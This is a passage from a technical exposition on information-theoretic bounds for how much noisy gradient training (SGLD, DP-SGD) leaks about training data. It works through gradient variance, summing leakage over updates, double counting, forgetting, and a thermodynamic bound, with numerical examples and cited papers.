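In the extreme case, the minibatch contains duplicates. If it consists of one record from each of ten patients, repeated ten times, V is v/10 = 1 and the bound is 25 nats. For one patient given the other nine, the bound is 2.5 nats instead of 0.025, because the patient contributes ten times as much to the gradient as a single record would, and the bound grows with the square of the contribution. Protecting people rather than individual records therefore requires counting all of a person's records together.

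### Variance over datasets and over the choice of batch

"Gradient variance" has two common meanings, and confusing them can make it seem that a gradient leaks nothing. In research on SGD, it often means the variation that comes from choosing the minibatch at random from a fixed training set. To measure leakage about the data, the variance must also include the randomness of the training examples themselves.

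In full-batch gradient descent, every update uses all n examples, so the variance over batches is zero. The update still carries information about the training set, because a different training set would have given a different gradient. The correct value of V is therefore v/n, the formula for b = n. Using the variance over batches instead would make the bound zero, wrongly implying that the update reveals nothing. With n = 1,000 and the other numbers from the worked example, the leakage is at most 0.25 nats about the dataset and at most 0.00025 nats about one example given the others.

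Smaller batches have both kinds of variance. If the parameters do not yet depend on the data, and the minibatch is a random subset without repeats, then

v/b = v/n + (v/b − v/n)

The term v/n is the variance of the full-batch gradient across datasets. The term in brackets is the average variance from the choice of batch. Wang and Mao obtain this total in their bound by adding the variance over batches to the squared distance between the full-batch gradient and the population mean. For n = 1,000 and b = 100, the variance of 0.1 consists of 0.01 from the dataset and 0.09 from the choice of batch.

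The right variance depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer has the whole training set and wants to find out which examples were in the minibatch, it is only the variance over batches, 0.09. If the observer has none of the data, it is the full 0.1. The update can't reveal more about the training set than about the minibatch, because the training set affects the update only through the minibatch. The bound for the minibatch therefore also holds for the training set.

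Negrea and colleagues' bound for full-batch training contains the variance of individual gradients across the training set. This variance estimates v, the variance between one example and another, and unlike the variance over batches, it does not vanish when b = n.

### Parameters that already depend on the data

Once training reuses examples, V has to be the variance of the gradient among datasets that could have led to the previous parameters.

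Seeing earlier updates can reduce V, the variance of the gradient given what the observer already knows. Suppose a model with one parameter w trains repeatedly on a single secret number z, with a loss of (w−z)². Let z be Gaussian, and let the signal and the noise have equal variance in the first update. Seeing that update halves the variance of z for the observer. The next gradient is 2(w−z), and the observer knows w, so the gradient's variance also halves, as does the bound on what the next update can add. Using the original variance would still give a valid bound, but a looser one.

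This conditional variance is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Wang, Gao and Calmon derive a bound in an appendix that doesn't require it. They fix the whole history of the parameters and the other n−1 examples, and apply the bound for a single update to the remaining example. They then average over histories and use the law of total variance, by which the average variance within groups is never larger than the overall variance. The resulting bound is ηβ/(4b²) times the overall variance of the example's gradient, where both the parameters and the data vary.

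The overall variance is easier to estimate, but it includes differences that the observer can predict. In the height example, suppose the starting guess varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The overall variance of one person's first gradient is then 4 × (0.25 + 0.01) = 1.04, which is 26 times the variance of 0.04 at a known w. Most of the overall variance comes from the starting guess, which the observer can see.

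In their experiments, Wang, Gao and Calmon estimated the variance by repeating each training run four times and comparing the minibatch gradients at the same step. Four runs can give only a rough estimate. Each run also needs new training data, because otherwise the estimate misses the variance over datasets, which is the only variance in full-batch training.

Measuring the variance of the gradient on new examples, with the trained parameters held fixed, is a shortcut that can badly underestimate what the next update reveals. Suppose one dataset in 500 contains a patient with a rare disease, and training on such a dataset activates a part of the model that responds only to that disease. The parameters then reveal that such a patient was in the data, and the next gradient depends on details of the patient's record. Almost all new examples give that part of the model a gradient of zero, so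 the measured variance is tiny. But the observer is still uncertain about the details, and the next update can reveal them.

### The covariance matrix

V adds up the variance in all directions and ignores how it is distributed among them. The covariance matrix Σ keeps this information. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the gradient's coordinates, which add up to V, and its other entries show how the coordinates vary together. The maximum-entropy argument then limits the leakage to

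½·ln det(I + (ηβ/2)·Σ)

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. For gradients that depend on earlier data, Σ must be the conditional covariance at the previous parameters. The formula is the sum over principal directions from the previous section, written without first finding those directions.

Suppose the gradients of two parameters each have a variance of 0.05, so V is again 0.1, and ηβ/2 = 50. If the two gradients are uncorrelated, the bound is 1.25 nats, as in the earlier two-parameter case. If their covariance is 0.04, the matrix I + 50Σ has 3.5 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Its determinant is 3.5² − 2² = 8.25, so the bound is 1.06 nats. If the gradients are always equal, the bound is ½·ln 6 = 0.90 nats.

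The formula with V gives 2.5 nats in all three cases. Correlation lowers the leakage because the two coordinates carry some of the same information. With a covariance of 0.04, the variance is 0.09 in the direction where both parameters move together and only 0.01 in the direction where they move apart, so the observer can measure the common movement fairly well but the difference poorly.

### Noise shaped to the gradient

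If the gradient varies much more in some directions than in others, adding the same noise in every direction seems wasteful. Let λᵢ be the gradient's variance in principal direction i and qᵢ the variance of the noise in that direction. The simple leakage bound is then

(η²/2)·Σ λᵢ/qᵢ

where Σ here means a sum over directions. Suppose the total noise variance is fixed. Moving a little noise from one direction to another stops helping when λᵢ/qᵢ² is the same everywhere, so the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of λᵢ.

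In the example with variances of 0.09 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.1, so three quarters of the noise should go in the direction with the larger variance. This lowers the simple bound from 2.5 to 2.0 nats. The logarithmic bound falls only from 1.06 to 1.04, because the square-root rule is best only when the noise is much stronger than the signal.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, prove a similar result for a bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. Anisotropic noise has different variances in different directions. They fix the total variance of the noise because otherwise the best noise would be infinite and the model would learn nothing. They constrain the total because, by a standard argument, if the loss has limited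 curvature, the noise affects the bound on the training loss after each step only through its total variance.

They show that the optimal noise covariance is proportional to the square root of the gradient's covariance in the population. In the proof, the noise can depend on the parameters but not on the training sample. They choose the reference distribution greedily, optimizing each step for the bound up to that point rather than for the whole run. With a fixed reference that has equal noise in all directions, they prove only that the best noise has the same principal directions as the gradient covariance of the training set, in the same order from largest to smallest.

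The variance of gradients in real networks can differ enormously between directions. In a network with 11,330 parameters, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest variance in any principal direction was about 10 million times the 500th largest. If all the variance were spread evenly over 500 directions, putting all the noise in those directions would reduce the simple bound by a factor of about 23 without increasing the total noise. But this would leave the other directions without noise, and if the gradient varied even slightly in one of them, the leakage could be infinite.

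They also compared shaped and equal noise when training this network on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With the same total noise, the training losses were almost the same, but shaped noise gave a smaller generalization gap. They see this as support for the view that the natural randomness of SGD helps models generalize, since its covariance has the same principal directions as the optimal noise. But the match is far from complete, because SGD's noise follows the gradient covariance and the optimal noise follows its square root. A ratio of 10 million between two directions in SGD's noise would be only about 3,200 in the optimal noise.

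A more serious problem for privacy is that the experiment used the gradient covariance of the training set to shape the noise, so the noise itself depended on the data. The scatter of the updates could then reveal something about the examples, as with the program that doubled its noise for one patient. Estimating the covariance from separate public data would avoid this, although a poor estimate would put too little noise in some directions.

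### Flatness of the loss

Wang, Gao and Calmon describe gradient variance as a measure of a particular kind of flatness. It measures how much the slope of the loss at a given point differs between examples. Researchers usually use "flat" in a different sense, to mean that the loss changes little when the parameters move a short way from a point in any direction, which requires low curvature.

The gradient's variance and the size of its mean can each be small when the other is large. Suppose the loss for an example is z·w, where z is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average loss over the population is flat, so the mean gradient is zero, but the gradient has a variance of 1. If every example is identical and has a sharply curved loss, the variance is zero even where the gradient is large.

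If the loss is the negative log-probability of the data and the model's probabilities are correct, then by a standard identity in statistics, the covariance of a single example's gradient equals the average curvature matrix of the loss. For heights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is (w−z)²/0.02 plus a constant. Its curvature is 100, and its gradient at w = 1.7 also has a variance of 100. When this identity holds, a flatter minimum does mean less leakage per update for the same η, β and b.

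When a neural network fits its training data perfectly, each training example's gradient becomes small once the network predicts its label with confidence, so the variance across the training set becomes small too. Wang, Gao and Calmon saw the measured variance become negligible as training converged, and they interpret this as the loss landscape becoming flatter. But the training loss can be flat because the network has memorized the labels, while new examples still have large and very different gradients at the same parameters.

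## Adding up leakage over many updates

A training run can have thousands of updates, and an observer who collects all the parameters can combine what the updates reveal. Pensia and colleagues proved that the total leakage is at most the sum of the bounds for the single updates. For SGLD, this sum is

Σ η(t)·β·V(t)/4

where η(t) is the step size at update t and V(t) is the variance of the minibatch gradient given the previous parameters. The published version has the logarithm and the cap L² in place of V(t), but the argument is the same.

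### The chain-rule proof

Write W(1:T) for the whole trajectory and B(1:T) for all the minibatches. Training releases some function f of the trajectory, such as its last entry. By the data processing inequality,

I(S; f(W(1:T))) ≤ I(S; W(1:T))

The training set affects the parameters only through the minibatches, so the same inequality gives

I(S; W(1:T)) ≤ I(B(1:T); W(1:T))

The chain rule then splits the trajectory into its updates:

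I(B(1:T); W(1:T)) = Σ I(B(1:T); W(t) | W(1:t−1))

Each term is what update t adds for an observer who already has all the earlier parameters. It still involves every minibatch and the whole history, so the next task is to reduce it to a single update. As a difference of entropies, the term is

h(W(t) | W(1:t−1)) − h(W(t) | W(1:t−1), B(1:T))

The previous parameters, W(t−1), and the current minibatch, B(t), determine everything in W(t) except the noise. Older parameters and other minibatches do not help to predict the noise, so the entropy after the minus sign is the entropy of the noise. The entropy before the minus sign cannot decrease if we condition only on W(t−1) instead of on all the earlier parameters. Each term is therefore at most I(B(t); W(t) | W(t−1)), the leakage of one noisy update, which is at most η(t)βV(t)/4.

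The published proof has an equals sign where this argument has "at most", so it assumes that the entropy stays the same when the observer forgets the older parameters. This is correct if every update uses new examples. If training reuses examples, the older parameters contain information about them and help to predict the next gradient, so forgetting those parameters raises the entropy. The theorem still holds because its proof needs only the inequality.

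Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply the chain rule directly to the training set, without going through the minibatches. Their version begins with a term for the initial parameters, I(S; W(0)), which is zero if training starts from random numbers but not if someone fine-tunes a model already trained on the same records. If that earlier training had no noise, this term can be infinite.

The chain rule is useful because each term in the sum has a simple upper bound. It does not make the leakage easier to calculate exactly. Negrea and colleagues point out that the terms are as unknown as the total, because they also depend on the unknown data distribution.

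### Averages and other functions of the trajectory

Since f can be any function, the bound holds for averages of the parameters as well as for the final parameters. It does not automatically hold if choosing what to release requires using the data again. Suppose a developer saves all T checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest training loss. Because there are T options, the choice can reveal up to ln T nats beyond what the trajectory reveals. For 5,000 checkpoints, that is about 8.5 nats.

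Because the bound is this general, it has to hold even when someone releases the entire trajectory, and later noise cannot erase a checkpoint that an observer already has. Wang, Gao and Calmon give this as the reason their bound for SGLD has no factor that shrinks the contribution of early updates.

### Choosing examples without looking at the parameters

The proof requires that the choice of the next minibatch not depend on the parameters, but it may depend on the data and on earlier choices. The proof therefore covers drawing examples at random, shuffling them and going through the whole set, and picking some examples more often because of their content.

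The argument fails if each minibatch is made up of the examples with the highest current loss. The next minibatch then reveals which examples the model fitted worst at W(t), and so reveals something about the noise in W(t). Knowing all the minibatches therefore leaves less uncertainty than the entropy of the noise implies, and a term in the sum can exceed the bound for one update. The step from the training set to the minibatches also fails, because the examples that were not picked must have had lower losses, so knowing them gives information about the parameters that the minibatches alone do not.

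Pensia and colleagues exclude methods that use the training set and the previous parameters to select each minibatch, and suggest that these methods may overfit. But we can still add up the leakage over updates by applying the chain rule directly to the training set. Someone who knows the training set and the previous parameters can work out which minibatch the rule selects, so again only the noise is unknown. The bound for each update is still ηβV/4, where V is now the variance of the selected minibatch's gradient.

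That variance can be very different from v/b, because the 100 worst-fitted examples out of 10,000 are not independent draws. A record can also leak without entering a minibatch, because if an update moves the model toward one patient's record, an observer learns that the model fitted the other patients better.

### Momentum

With momentum, each update also depends on a velocity u, which accumulates past gradients. Pensia and colleagues analyze the rule

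u(t) = γ·u(t−1) + η·g + noise

W(t) = W(t−1) − γ·u(t−1) − η·g + separate noise

where γ sets how much of the old velocity remains. The proof does not work for W alone, because knowing W(t−1) and the current minibatch no longer leaves only the noise unknown. The old velocity is also missing, and it depends on all the earlier minibatches.

Treating the velocity and the parameters as one combined list of 2d numbers solves this. The old list determines everything in the new one except the gradient and the noise, so the proof applies to the combined list. The gradient now appears twice, as η·g and −η·g, which doubles the variance of the signal and therefore the sum. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method computes the gradient at a point shifted by the velocity. It has the same bound because the combined list also determines that point.

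The bound doubles because the two noises are separate. If the program adds noise once to the gradient and computes both the velocity and the parameters from the result, an observer gets only one noisy copy of the gradient, and the bound does not double. If the program adds noise only to the parameters, the velocity is exact, and anyone who has two successive velocities can recover the gradient between them. This is a practical risk because checkpoints often include the velocity so that training can resume.

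### How fast the sum grows

If the step size and V are constant, the sum over T updates is T·ηβV/4, which grows linearly with T. In the worked example (η = 0.01, β = 10,000, V = 0.1), each update adds 2.5 nats. With n = 10,000 training examples and minibatches of 100, one pass through the data takes 100 updates and adds 250 nats. After 50 passes, or 5,000 updates, the sum is 12,500 nats, or 1.25 nats per example.

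Pensia and colleagues also consider a step size that shrinks as η(t) = c/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T, the sum is then at most

(cβV/4)·(1 + ln T)

Doubling the length of a long run adds only about (cβV/4)·ln 2 nats. In the worked example with c = 0.01, going from 5,000 to 10,000 updates would add 1.7 nats, compared with 12,500 nats for a constant step size.

The benefit of shrinking the step size depends on the kind of noise. The table shows the sums after 5,000 updates if the first update has a bound of 2.5 nats and V stays constant.

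| Noise | Constant step size | Step size c/t |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed variance | 12,500 nats | 4.1 nats |
| Langevin | 12,500 nats | 22.7 nats |
| Added to the gradient | 12,500 nats | 12,500 nats |

The small totals are partly misleading, because a run with such small steps hardly trains the model. With Langevin noise, the sum is βV/4 times the total step size, and βV/4 here is 250 nats per unit of step size. The step sizes add up to 50 when they are constant and only 0.09 when they shrink.

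An algorithm's name does not always show which row applies. In their SGLD experiments, Wang, Gao and Calmon gradually reduced the step size η but set β to 10⁶/(2η), which made the noise proportional to the step size, as in DP-SGD. The bound was therefore 125,000·V nats per update for any η, so the growth of the sum could slow only if V fell.

### Double counting

When training reuses examples, the sum can count the same information many times. In the earlier case, the observer lacks only one yes-or-no fact about the data. If every update uses the record that contains this fact, and the signal variance is a tenth of the noise variance in each update, the observer can average the noisy readings. T updates are then as informative as one update with a signal-to-noise ratio of T/10.

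After 10 updates, the sum of the bounds is 0.5 nats and the true leakage is 0.34. After 50 updates, the sum is 2.5 and the leakage is 0.66. The leakage cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the sum keeps growing and reaches 250 nats after 5,000 updates.

The terms of the chain rule add up exactly to the leakage of the trajectory, so nothing is counted twice. These exact terms shrink as the observer learns more. Replacing them with a variance that does not shrink makes the bound loose.

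This makes a large difference in the earlier example of a model that trains on a single secret number z with a loss of (w−z)². If z is Gaussian and the signal-to-noise ratio is again 0.1, the variance of the gradient for an observer who has seen t updates falls from V to V/(1 + 0.1t). Using this shrinking variance in the one-step bound gives a total of 1.55 nats after 200 updates, close to the true leakage of 1.52. Using the original variance at every step gives 10 nats.

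Part of the slack comes from the step where the observer forgets all but the latest parameters. In this example, the latest w jitters around z, so it reveals z only to within the size of the jitter, and the variance given the latest parameters stays above some minimum. As the history of w grows, it reveals z more and more precisely, so the variance given the whole history goes to zero.

In the worked example, the first pass involves no double counting because every minibatch is new. Later passes may repeat some of what the first revealed, depending on how much the observer has already learned about each direction of the gradient. Suppose the observer knows every example but one, and that example's gradient is Gaussian and depends on the example in the same way on every pass. The sum for 50 uses is 1.25 nats. If the gradient varies in only one direction, the true leakage is 0.63 nats, so about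 half of the sum is double counting. If the variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the true leakage is 1.248 nats. There is almost no double counting in this case because the observer still knows little about any one direction after 50 uses.

Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, showed how to avoid much of the double counting. They imagine k candidate records for each of the n places in the training set, one of which is drawn at random for the algorithm to use. An observer who has all the candidates can learn only which ones were drawn. The leakage about the draws is at most n·ln k nats, however long training lasts, and never exceeds the leakage about the training set. With two candidates for each of 10,000 places, the limit is 6,931 nats. The sum in the worked example exceeds this limit during the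 28th pass.

The leakage over a training run can be bounded by considering a forecaster who knows every training example but one and has two candidates for the missing one. The forecaster uses the earlier updates to estimate the probability that each candidate is in the training set, then predicts the next gradient by averaging the two candidates' gradients, weighted by these probabilities. Each update adds to the bound an amount proportional to the squared distance between the candidates' gradients times the squared error of the probability estimate. This squared error is 1/4 when the forecaster considers the candidates equally likely, and zero once the forecaster is sure of the right one, at which point the bound stops growing. A large difference between the gradients adds more to the bound at first, but it also helps the forecaster identify the right candidate sooner.

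They tested this on image classifiers trained with full-batch Langevin dynamics, and compared their bounds on the generalization gap with those of Negrea and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the forecaster could identify the right candidate almost perfectly after about 600 updates. The new bound ended at 72%, while the older one reached 4,113%. The true gap was 33%. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the forecaster did only slightly better than chance, and the two bounds were close, at 17% and 21%. The true gap was 0.55%, so most of the slack must come from something other than double counting.

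Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues extended the method to minibatches. They also noticed that when the forecaster is undecided, a large difference between the gradients can make the bound large, because the average of two distant predictions is close to neither. They replaced the reference distribution with a mixture of two Gaussians, one centered on each prediction. If the forecaster considers both predictions equally likely, one update then adds at most ln 2 to the bound, however far apart the gradients are.

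### Counting by example

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) shows that for independent examples, the leakages about the individual examples add up to at most the leakage about the whole training set. With a total of 12,500 nats, the average is therefore at most 1.25 nats per example, but this alone would allow one example to leak much more than the others.

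They then bound the leakage about each example separately, counting only the updates that use it. In the worked example, each use adds at most 0.025 nats, so the bound for every example is 1.25 nats after 50 uses. If the developer removed a patient's record after the first pass, that patient's bound would stay at 0.025 nats through the other 49 passes.

Bu and colleagues analyzed updates that use one example each. With larger minibatches, an update can reveal something about an example it does not use. Suppose one update reveals the sum of two patients' blood pressures, and a later update uses only the second patient's record and reveals that patient's blood pressure. Subtracting it from the sum gives the first patient's blood pressure, even though the later update did not use the first patient's record.

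Wang, Gao and Calmon avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows all but one of the n examples from the start. Updates that do not use the remaining example then add no leakage, because the observer already knows everything in them except the noise. As with a single update, the bound also covers observers who know less.

Counting by example helps most when the updates differ in size. Suppose training makes one pass through 10,000 examples, one at a time, with a step size of c/t at update t. If the leakage bound is 1 nat for the first example, it is 0.0001 nats for the last. Many bounds on the generalization gap depend on the square root of the leakage. Here the square root of the average leakage bound is 0.031, while the average of the square roots is 0.020, so counting by example lowers the bound on the gap by a factor of 1.6. Bu and colleagues show that this factor grows like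 √(ln n).

The total leakage is the same in both calculations, so the improvement comes entirely from the square root. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the improvement disappears with newer bounds on the gap that depend on the leakage rather than its square root.

### Counting by minibatch

Wang, Gao and Calmon's Proposition 4 treats each minibatch as one large example. It assumes that the developer divides the training set into fixed minibatches at the start and never reshuffles them. In the worked example, training uses each of the 100 minibatches 50 times, so the bound is 125 nats per minibatch and again 12,500 nats in total.

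The advantage is mainly practical, because training already computes the minibatch gradients. Recording them is enough to estimate their variance across repeated runs, without computing a separate gradient for each example.

The disadvantage appears when the estimate includes differences between runs. In the earlier height example, one person's first gradient had an overall variance of 1.04, of which 1.00 came from differences in the starting guess between runs. Averaging over 100 people reduces the remaining 0.04 to 0.0004, but everyone in a run shares the same starting guess, so the minibatch gradient still has a variance of 1.0004. With ηβ = 100, the bound for the first update is 25 nats for the minibatch, or 0.25 per person. Counting by example gives 0.0026 nats per person, about a hundredth as much.

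## What the final model alone reveals

An observer who sees only the final model may learn much less than the summed bound allows, because noise added in later steps can cover what earlier updates revealed. The difference is easiest to see in a case that can be solved exactly.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, and the loss for an example z is ½(w − z)². The examples are Gaussian with variance s², and every update uses all n of them, starting from w = 0. The gradient pulls w toward the mean of the training set, z̄, which varies between training sets with variance s²/n. Let βs²/n = 1, as with β = 10,000 and 10,000 examples of variance 1. The formulas are simplest in the continuous limit, where the time t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. The parameter at time t is then

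W(t) = (1 − e^(−t))·z̄ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance (1 − e^(−2t))/β. The signal has variance (1 − e^(−t))²/β, so the signal-to-noise ratio is tanh(t/2), and the final point reveals ½·ln(1 + tanh(t/2)) nats about the data.

An observer who sees the whole trajectory knows w at every moment, so each small movement gives a new noisy reading of z̄. Averaging these readings gives a signal-to-noise ratio of t/2, so the trajectory reveals ½·ln(1 + t/2) nats. The summed bound is t/4, because V = 1/β.

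| Time t | Updates at η = 0.01 | Summed bound | Trajectory | Final point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 nats | 0.20 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 nats | 0.90 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 100 | 10,000 | 25 nats | 1.97 nats | 0.35 nats |

The bound differs from the trajectory because of the double counting described in the previous section. Hiding the intermediate models accounts for the difference between the trajectory and the final point. The pull toward z̄ is proportional to w's distance from it, so the effect of any push on w shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. The final point therefore reflects only the last few units of training time, and gives as much information about z̄ as a single measurement with as much noise as signal.

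The leakage stays at 0.35 nats because every update reuses the same data. If training switches at t = 100 to public data that the observer knows, the current model reveals only 0.06 nats about the original data one unit of time later, and 0.00002 nats after five units. Someone who saved the earlier models still has the 1.97 nats of information about the original data.

This erasure depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is linear, −z·w, the gradient is the same everywhere and nothing pulls w back. The final point is then the sum of all the readings, and an observer who saw every intermediate model would need only that sum. Both the final model and the full path reveal ½·ln(1 + t/2) nats, so hiding the intermediate models does not reduce what is revealed.

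### What a single noisy update erases

Unlike the ordinary data processing inequality, a strong one guarantees that added noise removes at least a certain fraction of the information. Wang, Gao and Calmon use one to bound how much a model can retain from its early updates.

Take two parameter vectors a distance A apart, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation m to each coordinate. The two resulting distributions overlap, and the probability they have in common is 2Φ̄(A/2m), where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. If no two possible inputs are farther apart than A, the noise leaves at most a fraction

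1 − 2Φ̄(A/2m)

of whatever information the input carried.

To apply this to training, they assume that no gradient is longer than L and that the program moves the parameters back into a region of diameter R whenever they leave it. Before the program adds noise, any two possible parameter vectors are then at most R + 2ηL apart. They also assume that each record enters only one update. Later updates can't add information about that record, and each one multiplies the remaining information by the factor above, so it goes to zero as training continues.

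With realistic noise, this takes far too long to matter. In the worked example, m is 0.0014. Even if the whole region had a diameter of only 1, the overlap would be about e^(−62,500), and halving the information would take roughly e^(62,500) updates. For a single update to erase half the information, A would have to be at most 1.35 times the noise's standard deviation, a region far too small for training. Smaller steps slow the loss of information further. Halving η in Langevin training doubles the number of updates in a given time but roughly squares the overlap, from e^(−62,500) to e^(−125,000).

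The factor is so close to 1 because it does not depend on the loss. It must therefore cover the case where the parameters are known to be at one of two opposite ends of the region, and one noisy update barely obscures which. In the quadratic example, the gradient also moves the two possibilities closer together. After the private data are last used, each update with η = 0.01 erases about 2% of a weak trace, so half of it is gone after about 35 updates.

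### Decay through a log-Sobolev inequality

Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, use the loss as well as the noise. They compare training on two independently drawn datasets, S and S′, and track the KL divergence between the two resulting parameter distributions. The average of this divergence over pairs of datasets is at least the leakage of the current model, so any upper bound on the average also bounds the leakage.

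Let K be the divergence at some moment of continuous full-batch training. They show that

dK/dt ≤ (β/2)·G − J/(2β)

Here G is the average squared distance between the two datasets' gradients at the same parameters, and it measures how quickly the data drive the two distributions apart. J is the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log-densities, and it describes how the noise smooths away the differences.

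A useful bound requires J to be large whenever K is large. A log-Sobolev inequality for a distribution π guarantees this by bounding the divergence of any other distribution from π by a constant c times the corresponding J. The noise then removes divergence at a rate proportional to the amount present, so the divergence rises only until it is removed as fast as it is added.

If the curvature of the loss is at least κ in every direction, their result becomes

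dK/dt ≤ (β/2)·G − (κ/4)·K

In the quadratic example, κ = 1 and the average of G is 2/β, so the inflow is 1 nat per unit of time. The divergence is therefore at most 4·(1 − e^(−t/4)), which never exceeds 4 nats. The true average divergence is tanh(t/2), which never exceeds 1, and the leakage is at most 0.35. The bound of 4 nats is loose, but the summed bound is larger from about t = 16 onward and reaches 25 nats at t = 100.

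The main theorem covers SGLD with minibatches and finite steps, and it allows the loss to have many local minima. It requires that the gradient change at a limited rate and that, far from the origin, gradient steps pull the parameters back strongly enough to keep them from drifting away, a condition called dissipativity. It also requires a Gaussian starting distribution, a small enough step size and a β above a certain minimum. The bound grows in proportion to ηT at first and then stops growing.

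The bound is less useful in the general case because it contains a term unrelated to the difference between datasets, so it stays positive even if all datasets give identical gradients. This term can be removed for losses with curvature in every direction, and for bounded losses with a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² on the parameters.

The more serious problem is that the guaranteed decay can be very slow. For a non-convex loss whose absolute value never exceeds C, with that penalty, the proof replaces κ with λ/e^(8βC). With C = 1, the exponential is about 3,000 for β = 1, 5·10³⁴ for β = 10, and e^(80,000) for β = 10,000. The bound still levels off, but at a height proportional to e^(8βC).

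This reflects how training behaves, not only a weakness of the proof. Naldi, Rando and colleagues point out in *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) that the log-Sobolev constant can grow exponentially with both β and the number of parameters, because the noise rarely carries the parameters over barriers in the loss. The typical time to cross a ridge of height h between two valleys grows like e^(βh), which is e^(100) for β = 10,000 and h = 0.01. If an early minibatch pushed the model into one valley, the final model still reveals which one.

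Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, extend the method to algorithms without Gaussian noise. Their version covers any algorithm that always applies the same rule to the current parameters, the data and fresh randomness. They let the updates happen at random moments, one per unit of time on average, which turns a step-by-step algorithm into a continuous process. Up to constants, the complexity term in their bound is

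∫ e^(−γ(T−t))·Δ(t) dt

where Δ(t) measures how far the update at time t differs from a reference update that does not use the data, and γ is the rate of forgetting. An update made long before the end counts for little. The difficulty is to find a reference process that forgets quickly and also stays close to the actual training. Their guarantee also applies to an average over the random number of updates, not to the model after exactly T updates.

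### The second law of thermodynamics

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a bound on the final model that does not depend on how fast training forgets. Let p₀ be the distribution of the initial parameters and p_t the distribution at time t for a given training set. Let F be the average training loss, which is never negative. For continuous Langevin training, they prove that at every time t

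D(p_t‖p₀) ≤ β·(average F under p₀ − average F under p_t)

The right-hand side is at most β times the expected initial loss. Since p₀ does not depend on the data, we can use it as the reference distribution Q from the derivation of the one-step bound. The average of D(p_t‖p₀) over training sets is therefore at least the leakage I(S; W(t)), so the leakage is also at most β times the expected initial loss.

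The proof starts from the stationary distribution p∞, which training leaves unchanged once the parameters have it. Its density is

p∞(w) = p₀(w)·e^(−βF(w))/Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1.

Now imagine two runs on the same data, one starting from p₀ and the other from p∞. Both go through the same random process, and by the data processing inequality, the same processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. After time t, the first run has distribution p_t and the second still has p∞, so

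D(p_t‖p∞) ≤ D(p₀‖p∞)

This is a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. If p∞ is uniform, it reduces to the statement that entropy never decreases.

The next step is to replace p∞ by p₀ on the left. From the formula for p∞, the log ratio ln(p∞/p₀) equals −βF − ln Z. Adding this to ln(p_t/p∞) and averaging over p_t gives

D(p_t‖p₀) = D(p_t‖p∞) − β·(average F under p_t) − ln Z

The same formula, averaged over p₀ with the sign reversed, gives

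D(p₀‖p∞) = β·(average F under p₀) + ln Z

If we substitute the second law into the first of these equations and then use the other, ln Z cancels, leaving the bound. The cancellation is useful because Z is an integral over all possible parameters, which nobody can compute for a large network.

In physical terms, F is the energy and 1/β is the temperature. A system can become more ordered only by releasing energy, and at a lower temperature the same release allows more order. Likewise, the parameters can concentrate on settings that suit the training data only to the extent that the loss falls, and a larger β allows more concentration for the same fall.

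The proof never requires the process to get close to p∞, so the bound holds even when the loss landscape is full of ridges. It grows only linearly with β, whereas the log-Sobolev argument can give an exponential. The proof needs D(p₀‖p∞) as well as D(p∞‖p₀), which is why the loss at the start of training appears in the result. Harel and colleagues show that if only D(p∞‖p₀) is small, a model could generalize well at the beginning and end of training but not in the middle.

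#### How loose the bound is

We can test the bound on the quadratic example again. The theorem does not allow a fixed starting point, so let the initial w be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep β = 10,000. Training reduces the average loss by about 0.5, so the bound is about 5,000 nats. The actual divergence from p₀ is about 4.1 nats in the long run, and the leakage is 0.35.

Part of this slack arises because the divergence from initialization includes movement that doesn't depend on the particular training set. Here, almost any training set would concentrate w near zero, so an observer could have predicted most of the change. The gradient's length likewise includes a predictable part that its variance excludes. The rest of the slack arises because β times the fall in loss can be much larger than the actual concentration.

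In the running example, each pass of minibatch training adds 250 nats to the summed bound. If β = 10,000 and the classifier initially gives each of two labels a probability of ½, its initial loss is 0.693 and the new bound is 6,931 nats, however long training lasts. This equals the earlier limit for two candidates per record only because β and n are both 10,000. With 1,000 labels, the initial loss would be about 6.9 and the bound about 69,000 nats.

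The sum is for minibatches and finite steps, while the theorem is for full-batch training in continuous time, so only the orders of magnitude of the two numbers can be compared. If all 10,000 examples enter every update, V falls to v/n = 0.001, and the sum grows by 2.5 nats per unit of time. At η = 0.01, the sum would then take about 277,000 updates to reach 6,931 nats. The summed bound is tighter for any shorter full-batch run, provided that V stays at 0.001.

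#### Conditions on the training process

The theorem is restricted to continuous time because it needs a stationary distribution with a known formula. SGLD with finite steps has a somewhat different stationary distribution, which is usually unknown. One remedy is to add a test that rejects some proposed updates, as in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, so that the stationary distribution is exactly the one in the proof. Noise whose strength varies by direction causes the same difficulty. Dupuis and colleagues object that it is unclear whether many algorithms have a stationary distribution, and that its formula may be intractable when one exists.

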